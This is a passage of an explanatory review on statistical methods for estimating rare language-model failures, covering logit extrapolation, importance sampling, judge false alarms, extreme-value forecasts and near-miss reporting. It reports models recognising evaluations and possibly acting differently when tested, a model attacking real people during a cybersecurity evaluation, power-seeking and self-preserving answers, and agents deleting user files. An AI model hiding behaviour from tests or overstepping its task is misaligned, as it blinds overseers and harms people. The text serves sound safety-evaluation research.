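Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant but do without importance weights. Their method, logit path extrapolation, blends the logits of the two models, which are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

blended logits = α × original's logits + (1 − α) × variant's logits

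With α at 1 this is the original model, and with α at 0 it is the variant. If the odds of complying depended on a single token, and were 1 to 10,000 for the original and 1 to 1 for the variant, they would be 1 to 100 halfway between. Compliance is common enough at such intermediate points to measure cheaply. The method has three steps:

1. Start near the original, at α = 0.95, and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, generating 10 answers at each step, until at least half of them comply.
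2. Move back towards the original, generating between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using the points below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and generated 100,000 reference answers to each. They kept only the requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these had at least one compliant answer among the 100,000. They measured success by the AUC, here the chance that a method ranks a random request with a compliant answer above a random request without one. Extrapolation reached the same AUC as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and also beat importance sampling.

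The importance sampling in this comparison was much simpler than Angell and colleagues' version. Pernice and Aranguri drew whole answers from the less safe variant and describe no mixing, switching or tuning. Each answer's weight therefore depended on every token in it, which is the problem switching is meant to avoid. Their result shows that extrapolation can beat an untuned proposal, but not that it would beat a tuned one.

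The AUC also depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot the extrapolated and measured rates together for individual requests but don't report how far apart the two are on average.

The method can rank two requests correctly and still overestimate both rates, even without sampling error. Suppose again that one token determines whether the model complies, and that the variant complies 99% of the time. The logarithm of the odds then follows a straight line exactly, but the logarithm of the probability bends downward as it approaches the original. A line fitted to compliance rates between 1% and 50% is therefore not steep enough. If the original's true rate is 1 in a million, the line gives about 4 in a million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the line gives about 3 in 100,000. Real answers involve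 many tokens, so the curve could bend in either direction. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

Such estimates are useful for choosing which requests to test more thoroughly. Judging the rates themselves requires a measure of how wrong they are, and the choice of measure can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare methods on small models. One established measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is:

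r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate / estimated rate

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu found that a method that tends to overestimate could do best under penalties like this, while a less biased method often did better when errors in both directions counted about equally. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. A tester deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer an overestimate.

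### Estimating rare outputs from a score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't need a less safe variant. They use a score that measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour of interest, and they sample each answer x with a probability proportional to:

p(x) × e^(b × score of x)

When b is 0, this is the original model's distribution, and a larger b favours answers with higher scores. To sample from this distribution, the program cuts an existing answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result according to a rule that keeps the answers in the proportions set by the distribution. The program repeats this many times for each of several values of b, then combines the answers and reweights them to match the original model's distribution.

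Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. According to the public summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts included some with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling can't confirm a figure that low, so the researchers checked whether their estimates changed when they ran the sampler for longer. Some estimates for the most extreme cases changed by nearly 100%, and they conclude that these are probably of the right order of magnitude.

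The framework also includes confidence intervals and a stage for studying the rare outputs. Many of the hardest texts to read repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu", so a filter that counts repeated tokens as the model writes might catch them with little compute.

A suitable score is hard to find for harmful answers. A yes-or-no judge can't show whether one refusal is closer to a harmful answer than another. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a substitute score that varies smoothly, but this may be hard for some kinds of harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

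### When the judge makes more errors than the model

An automated judge's error rate can be much higher than the rate of harmful answers. Let p be the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful (p), and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (s) and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones (f), it flags about 11 answers in 10,000, and ten of those are harmless. Checking importance sampling against plain sampling can't reveal this problem when both use the same judge, as in Angell and colleagues' study.

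Counting requests with at least one harmful answer is especially sensitive to false alarms. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time. The judge wasn't this unreliable with Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged none of the 10,000 answers to each of 82% of the requests. But models refuse in different styles, so the judge could have made more mistakes with Llama-3.1-8B.

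*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Many of these answers came from jailbreak attacks, which can distort a model's writing, so the figure may not apply to ordinary requests. The study also found that attacks generating many answers can appear more successful simply because they accumulate false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested models that respond to audio, people checked 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and 3 missed harmful answers. The false alarms were all clear refusals followed by harmless information, such as why the request was dangerous.

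As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the problems that automated judges flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company's judges flagged 140,000 problems in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The company then rewrote the judges' instructions so that only clear, serious problems counted, chose the best judge model for each kind of problem, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree. On a set of test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 49% (43 of 88).

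The new judges also caught all 570 failures in a separate test, but those failures were deliberately obvious, so the stricter rules may miss subtler ones. Running the same judge again removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Using several different judges may not help enough either, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

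A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the estimate by solving the equation above for p:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

At low rates, this requires knowing f very precisely. Suppose people label 2,000 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 2 of them. The 95% interval for f is then about 0.1 to 3.6 per 1,000. If the judge flags 1.1 answers per 1,000 overall, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1 per 1,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by adding limits on how bad the judge could plausibly be, but this introduces a small bias.

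Having people read the flagged answers is often more practical. With importance sampling, they could check 100 flagged answers, each chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and multiply the estimate by the share they confirm as harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

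### Failures that the less safe variant does not share

A less safe variant may make some kinds of harmful answer common and leave others rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage. For example, the original model might sometimes comply immediately and sometimes refuse, then give the same information in a story. If the variant almost never refuses first, its answers will probably include no such stories, and the estimate will omit them.

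Mixing ensures that the stories remain possible, but they may still be rare. If α is 0.5 and the original takes over after 10 tokens, the proposal could produce them up to 1,024 times less often than the original. Extrapolation can also miss them, because it fits the line where immediate compliance is common and never measures the original's other way of failing.

Liu, Didier and colleagues show that an estimate can become much less accurate when the proposal suits only some of the failures. They tuned Angell and colleagues' method to find highly toxic children's stories, and its estimate was off by 3%. When they lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same samples, the error rose to 58%, because the proposal had produced too few milder stories.

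The better versions of the paper's own method, weighted ensemble sampling, had errors of only 1% to 2% after the same change. The method draws every token from the original model, so it doesn't require a less safe variant. At intervals, the program groups similar unfinished answers, copies some in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate. The gain in efficiency can be small. For one prompt that produced a toxic story about 1 in 80,000 times, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

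A coding agent's most important failures may have nothing to do with refusing. An agent that redefines a variable and deletes the user's home folder has made a mistake while carrying out a legitimate request. A variant that refuses less often would probably make the same mistake about as rarely as the original, so sampling from it would save few samples. The tester would need a variant that is careless with files in the same ways as the original, but more often.

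## Estimating failures across all the requests a language model will receive

A tester who can measure how often a model answers one request harmfully still has to find out which requests are dangerous. People will send requests that no tester thought of, and a failure may depend on an unusual detail. For example, a coding agent can safely delete most old folders, but not one that contains a junction (a link to another folder). The failure rate in use is an average over all requests, so it depends on both how common the dangerous ones are and how the model responds to them.

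### Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem. The models always pick the most probable next token, so the same input always gives the same output and only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model output one particular token.

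The researchers used three small transformers (the standard type of neural network for language), with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, random English words and scraps of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probability of each output token, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

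Such small probabilities matter because real inputs may differ from test inputs. If no input is more than a million times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most a million times the rate in testing. Guaranteeing a rate in use below 1 in 1,000 would then require a rate in testing below 1 in a billion.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, with a proposal distribution that favours inputs likely to produce the target. One of them, independent token gradient importance sampling, handles each position in the input separately. It estimates how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, the score that the model gives the target, and then draws tokens with a probability proportional to:

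original probability × e^(estimated increase / T)

The constant T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. A token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so the program alternates between drawing new inputs and updating its estimates.

This method can miss combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for instance, no single token looks helpful by itself. The other method, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, therefore scores the whole input, and aims to draw each input with a probability proportional to:

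original probability × e^(target's logit / T)

It does this with a random walk that replaces one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change, so that inputs appear in these proportions in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from a program that searches for jailbreaks.

### Why a failed search gives an estimate of zero

An importance sampling estimate adds up the weights of the inputs that produced the target. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero, whatever the true probability is.

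This is most likely to happen with the safest models. Developers often use similar searches for adversarial training, in which they find inputs that cause a failure and train the model to handle them correctly. The triggers that remain after this training tend to be ones the search can't find. A tester who then runs the same kind of search gets zero whether the model has no triggers left or only well-hidden ones.

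The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability that an input will produce it, 1 in 2^256.

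The third method, quadratic logit decomposition, also avoids the search. Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, its internal state is a list of numbers called an activation. The method runs the model on random inputs and splits each activation into two parts. The first part lies along a single direction, chosen because a relatively small shift in that direction would make the model output the target. The second is the remainder. The method then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimated probability of the target is the share of synthetic activations that would produce it.

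Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is unusually high in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, independently of the other. The true probability of the target is then 1 in 100 million, so there is only a 0.07% chance that any of 65,536 inputs produces it. But on average, about 6.6 of those inputs will have a high first part and about 6.6 will have a high second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, of which about 43 produce the target, matching the true probability.

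The method assumes that the two parts are independent, so its estimate would be the same even if a high first part always ruled out a high second part, making the true probability zero. Rescaling the activations removes any correlation between the two parts, but they can still depend on each other in other ways. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the search methods. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

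The method also depends on both parts contributing to the event. In Wu and Hilton's examples with normally distributed parts, detecting an event with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 30,000 samples if the parts contribute equally, about 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one contributes.

Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition on average. On the four-layer model, the average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.48 for the Metropolis–Hastings method, 1.92 for the independent-token method, 2.16 for quadratic logit decomposition and 2.62 for the best single guess for all tokens, which stands in for plain sampling. An estimate about 4 times too low, or 11 times too high, would have a loss of 1.48. On the one-layer model, the independent-token method did slightly better than Metropolis–Hastings, probably because combinations of tokens matter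 less in smaller models.

These scores don't show the problem caused by estimates of zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula that includes a small added constant. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

### How the scoring rule changes the best method

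Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without this adjustment and fixed a bug in quadratic logit decomposition. This time, the search methods did much worse than quadratic logit decomposition because many of their estimates for the rarest tokens were zero.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. It scores each activation by taking the target token's logit and subtracting the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score reaches zero. In each round, the program keeps the highest-scoring 40% of its 2,000 activations and replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept. At that rate, reaching an event with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The program can measure progress in every round, whereas a search through text must eventually find a complete input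 that works.

In the scoring rule they use to compare the methods, a setting called α controls how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. With α at 2, the rule is the Itakura–Saito loss with a tiny constant ε added to both probabilities, which keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero:

r − ln r − 1, where r = (true rate + ε) / (estimated rate + ε)

With α at 1.5, and ignoring ε, the loss after weighting for the size of the true rate is:

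2 × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

This is the same for r and 1/r, so it treats errors in both directions equally.

| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate. But imperfect methods make different kinds of error, and α determines which errors are penalised more. Suppose one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, while another's are exactly right nine times in ten and 1,000 times too low otherwise. The second method has the lower average loss when α is 1.5 (5.9 compared with 16.2), but the first does when α is 2 (3.6 compared with 99).

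In the benchmark, the method with the lower loss depended on α. With α at 1.5, splitting had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for quadratic logit decomposition. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition had the lower loss on all three models, by factors of 5 to 85. Quadratic logit decomposition usually overestimates, while splitting is less biased but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low.

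A tester who is most worried about underestimates might therefore choose quadratic logit decomposition, but its overestimates can be very large. Its loss of 67 on the one-layer model is the same as if every estimate were about 1,300 times too high. An error of that size would make a failure rate of 1 in a billion look like more than 1 in a million. Dividing every estimate by 1,300 wouldn't fix this, because the overestimation is worse for the rarest tokens.

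The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε. In the main results with α at 2, ε was 3.3 in ten trillion, so the penalty was about 3,000 when the true rate was 1 in a billion and about 30 million when it was 1 in 100,000. A larger ε makes the search methods look much better. Parulekar and Liu found that the comparison between splitting and quadratic logit decomposition was stable across most of the values of ε they tried.

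Splitting also relies on assumptions. To keep the altered activations realistic, the program compares them with a distribution fitted to real ones, and the estimate depends on how quickly that distribution's tails thin out. In a test on hexadecimal inputs, estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 tokens with a bell curve, but for only one with the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally use. The program may also reach activations that no text would produce, and each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from quadratic logit decomposition.

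Even the benchmark's true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. With α at 1.5, splitting no longer did better on every model after Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, though it kept its advantage when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

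None of these methods is ready to certify a coding agent. The experiments use tiny models and random strings of tokens, and the failure they estimate is a single output token, which a developer could block. By contrast, a deleted home folder results from a series of commands. Wu and Hilton suggest defining more realistic failures by using another model to check the output, for example for a bug in some code, but their experiments don't include any failures of this kind.

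### Extrapolating from the riskiest test requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses large models and realistic requests to forecast what will happen when many more requests arrive. The forecast starts from each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. The method has five steps:

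1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test requests scored at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n future requests, set the share to 1/n. The line gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−score)).

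(The paper prints the formula in the last step with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose a tester evaluates 1,000 requests and the fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. On that line, a request at the edge of the riskiest 1% has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 (1 in 100 million), and one at the edge of the riskiest 0.1% has a probability of 10^−4. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the exponent. The table compares this forecast with one from a normal distribution of scores that passes through the same two points.

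| Number of requests | Riskiest request, Gumbel tail | Riskiest request, normal tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4% |

If the line also holds for even rarer requests, sending the model 1,000 random requests once each has only a 0.6% chance of producing a harmful answer. With 100,000 requests, the chance is 44%. A small test could easily find no harmful answers, and the same model could then produce one in use.

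The choice of tail matters even more for estimating how many requests are dangerous. Under the Gumbel tail, 1 request in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, compared with only about 1 in 500,000 under the normal tail. The log-normal fit, which Jones and colleagues use as a comparison method, has the normal tail. It also fits all the test requests instead of the top ten, so ordinary requests largely determine its forecast for the most dangerous ones.

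### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 requests designed to elicit the answer. The researchers forecast the results for large sets of these requests from separate sets of 100 to 1,000. They measured error on a logarithmic scale, so the averages translate into factors:

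| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The Gumbel forecasts of the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights the extrapolations from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten.

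With 1,000 test requests, the Gumbel forecasts were clearly better than the log-normal ones at every scale, but with 100 they were no better at forecasting for 10,000 requests. The top ten of 100 requests are the riskiest 10%, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply.

Jones and colleagues' Gumbel forecasts tended to be too high, which is usually the safer error. They were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a perfect estimate of the level that 1 request in n exceeds on average would be lower than the riskiest of n requests 63% of the time.

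Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which a program can calculate without generating any answers. Real answers can give the same information in many ways, so in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for the riskiest request were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that it would be no riskier than the worst test request. When every test request had less than a 50% chance of producing an answer with the key term, but at least one request in the larger set had more than a 50% chance, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

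Sampling hundreds of answers to every request takes a lot of compute and can't measure elicitation probabilities far below 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling like that of Angell and colleagues could estimate these smaller probabilities.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts were most needed on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the bad answer, but the difference was smaller there, with errors of 14 points for their method and 18 for the log-normal fit.

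The largest sets in these experiments had at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test sets. A forecast for a billion requests from a test of 1,000 would have to extend the line to a set a million times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they had no data to check this.

### When users' requests differ from the test requests

The forecasts assume that test requests and future requests come from the same distribution. The experiments met this assumption by design, because the same language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. They therefore tested how accurately the method forecasts failures across a larger number of requests, but not across a different mix of requests.

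A change in the mix of requests can have the same effect as a large increase in volume. If attackers make the most dangerous requests ten times as common as they were in the test, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will be about as dangerous as was forecast for the riskiest of 100,000. In the example, its elicitation probability will be 10% instead of 1%. The fitted line contains no information about new kinds of requests that were missing from the test.

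Users also adapt their requests to the model's answers. An attacker who gets a partial answer can build on it in the next request. Successive requests are then no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, and they become more dangerous as the attacker learns. Jones and colleagues consider attackers who don't adapt in this way.

Requests from past use or a small public trial resemble future requests more closely than invented ones do. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would let it account for gradual changes. A sudden change, such as a new jailbreak that spreads within hours, could still cause harm before the forecast is updated.

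Wu and Hilton propose a test distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. As in the earlier calculation, the failure rate under this distribution would put an upper bound on the failure rate in use, but the bound weakens as the distribution gets wider. If some real inputs were a trillion times as likely in use as in the test, a test failure rate of 1 in a billion would not guarantee any limit on the failure rate in use.

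### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model on the same requests it receives in real use may not be enough to estimate its failures if it can tell the two situations apart. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

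Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that it believes are real and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but never in real use, the test will show a failure rate of 4 in 100,000, which is 25 times too low. A larger test would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. A forecast based on elicitation probabilities would also be wrong, because the model's suspicion would have lowered the probabilities used to fit the line.

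The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's audit looked for transcripts in which signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a tester can't correct the measured failure rate.

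Discarding the tests in which a model mentions its suspicion wouldn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK AISI tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

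Models also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester who excluded those cases from a failure count would be assuming that the model can reliably tell when its actions have real consequences.

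## Counting near misses when most go unreported

When a coding agent rarely loses data, its operator can count near misses instead, such as a wrong deletion that the user cancels just in time. Near misses are usually far more common than losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

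Larger counts make changes easier to detect. Suppose one version of the agent has 400 near misses in a million tasks and the next version has 200. If neither loses any data, their loss records are identical, but the difference between their near-miss counts is about eight times its standard error. A near miss can also reveal a cause, such as a junction, that nobody had thought to test. However, people who get away with a near miss may become more willing to take the same risk again.

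### Whether near misses predict accidents

To forecast losses from near misses, an operator has to know how often a near miss becomes a loss. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, gave the best-known answer in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing harmless accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

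The hospital study had between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one, while Heinrich had ten. The study covered only reported incidents. If staff reported every major injury but only a tenth of the harmless incidents, the true ratio of harmless incidents to major injuries would be ten times the reported ratio.

The ratio also varies from one hazard to another. Suppose an operator records 1,000 risky deletions a year, nearly all of them near misses. Of these, 900 involve cache folders, where 1 in 10,000 risky deletions destroys something valuable, and 100 involve junctions, where 1 in 20 does. The expected losses each year are 0.09 from caches and 5 from junctions. Stopping every risky cache deletion would cut the number of risky deletions by 90% but the losses by less than 2%.

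Weighting near misses by severity helps only if the weights are realistic. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes that hospitals score each near miss on a four-point scale, from minor to catastrophic, and add up the scores. If a cache deletion scored 1 and a junction deletion scored 4, stopping the cache deletions would still cut the total by 69%. A junction deletion would need 500 times the weight of a cache deletion to reflect the chance of a loss.

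Near misses alone can't tighten the upper bound on losses. If a million tasks include 400 near misses and no losses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 losses per 400 such events. At 400 events per million tasks, that is 3 losses per million tasks, the same bound that the million tasks without a loss give on their own. Tightening the bound requires separate evidence about how often these events end in a loss. The operator could get some by replaying the 400 tasks many times on disposable machines.

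Wei and Heim cite research showing that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. This is most likely when the two share a cause, so an operator should count near misses separately for each cause.

### What hospital staff report

Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a hospital in Nanchong, China, for *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026). In the previous year, 1,551 of the nurses had seen at least one near miss, most commonly a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 478 of those 1,551 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

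The 30.8% is the share of nurses who reported at least one near miss, not the share of near misses they reported. If all 1,551 nurses saw five near misses each, and the 478 reporters each reported one, the nurses reported only 6% of what they saw. If the reporters each saw and reported ten, and the other nurses saw one each, they reported 82%. The survey recorded numbers in ranges such as "2–5", so Li and colleagues could not calculate a rate per event. Several nurses may also have seen the same near miss, in which case one report would have been enough to record it.

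Nurses who rated the reporting system more highly were more likely to have used it. Those whose rating was one standard deviation higher had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported. For example, if one nurse had a 31% chance of having reported, a nurse with a rating one standard deviation higher would have a 49% chance. Nurses who saw more barriers, such as blame, lack of time or damage to working relationships, were less likely to have reported. The survey can't show that a better system would increase reporting, because nurses who have used a system may rate it more highly as a result. But the association remained when Li and colleagues left out the question about feedback, whose answers earlier reporting could most easily have affected.

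Interviews help explain why staff don't report near misses. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, asked 40 staff at a hospital in Ontario about safety problems that they could solve on the spot. Most fixed the problem and didn't report it. One nurse described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing and putting it back, and said staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every such mistake. A junior doctor saw no need to report an injection of the wrong type of insulin because colleagues had noticed early and the patient was fine. Another said requests for scans got lost all the time and nobody ever reported it.

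These habits hide some near misses more than others. Staff tended not to report mistakes they had caught, or problems so common that they seemed a normal part of the job. The hazards an organisation meets most often may therefore be among the least visible in its records.

### What aviation's confidential system changed

American aviation made it less risky for people to file reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate them. The system removes identifying details from reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has provided safety information unavailable from other sources.

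The system has received two million reports, but that total doesn't show what share of near misses people report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of the share for one type of event: people report about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of these reports reach the FAA through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. Collisions with birds may be easier to count than most near misses because they often leave physical evidence.

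Copying the confidentiality rules hasn't always worked. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would readily join such a scheme, since they compete intensely and disclose little about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

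### When reports rise as danger falls

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × near misses per unit of exposure × share reported

Suppose a company's coding agent had 1,000 near misses last year and users reported 20% of them. This year the agent has 500, but the company has added a simple reporting button and users report 50%. Reports rise from 200 to 250, although near misses have halved. A manager who judged the agent by the number of reports would conclude that it had become more dangerous, and might remove the button.

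Hospitals face the same ambiguity, which As'ad's framework is meant to address. The framework begins by tracking near misses per 1,000 patient-days and using control charts, which show whether a change is larger than chance would usually produce. These steps account for changes in exposure and random variation but not for changes in reporting. In the example, the reported rate would still rise by 25% even if exposure were the same in both years.

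As'ad also uses the ratio of reported near misses to reported harmful events. Suppose data losses fall from 10 to 5 and users report every loss. The reported ratio then rises from 20 to 50, while the true ratio stays at 100. As'ad recommends interpreting such figures alongside harm rates and surveys of staff attitudes. Here, the fall in losses would suggest that reporting had improved, but a fall from 10 to 5 could easily happen by chance. If an agent had no losses in either year, there would be no such clue. The company therefore has to estimate the share of near misses that go unreported.

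### Estimating the unseen total from two channels

Two separate ways of finding near misses can reveal how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company's automatic monitoring finds 60 near misses, users report 50, and 15 appear in both lists. Monitoring therefore found 15 of the 50 near misses that users reported, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all near misses, the 60 it found imply a total of 200:

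total = (found by monitoring × reported by users) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The company knows about 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 near misses, so the estimate implies it has missed another 105. The estimate is imprecise because only 15 near misses appear in both lists. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 260 for the total.

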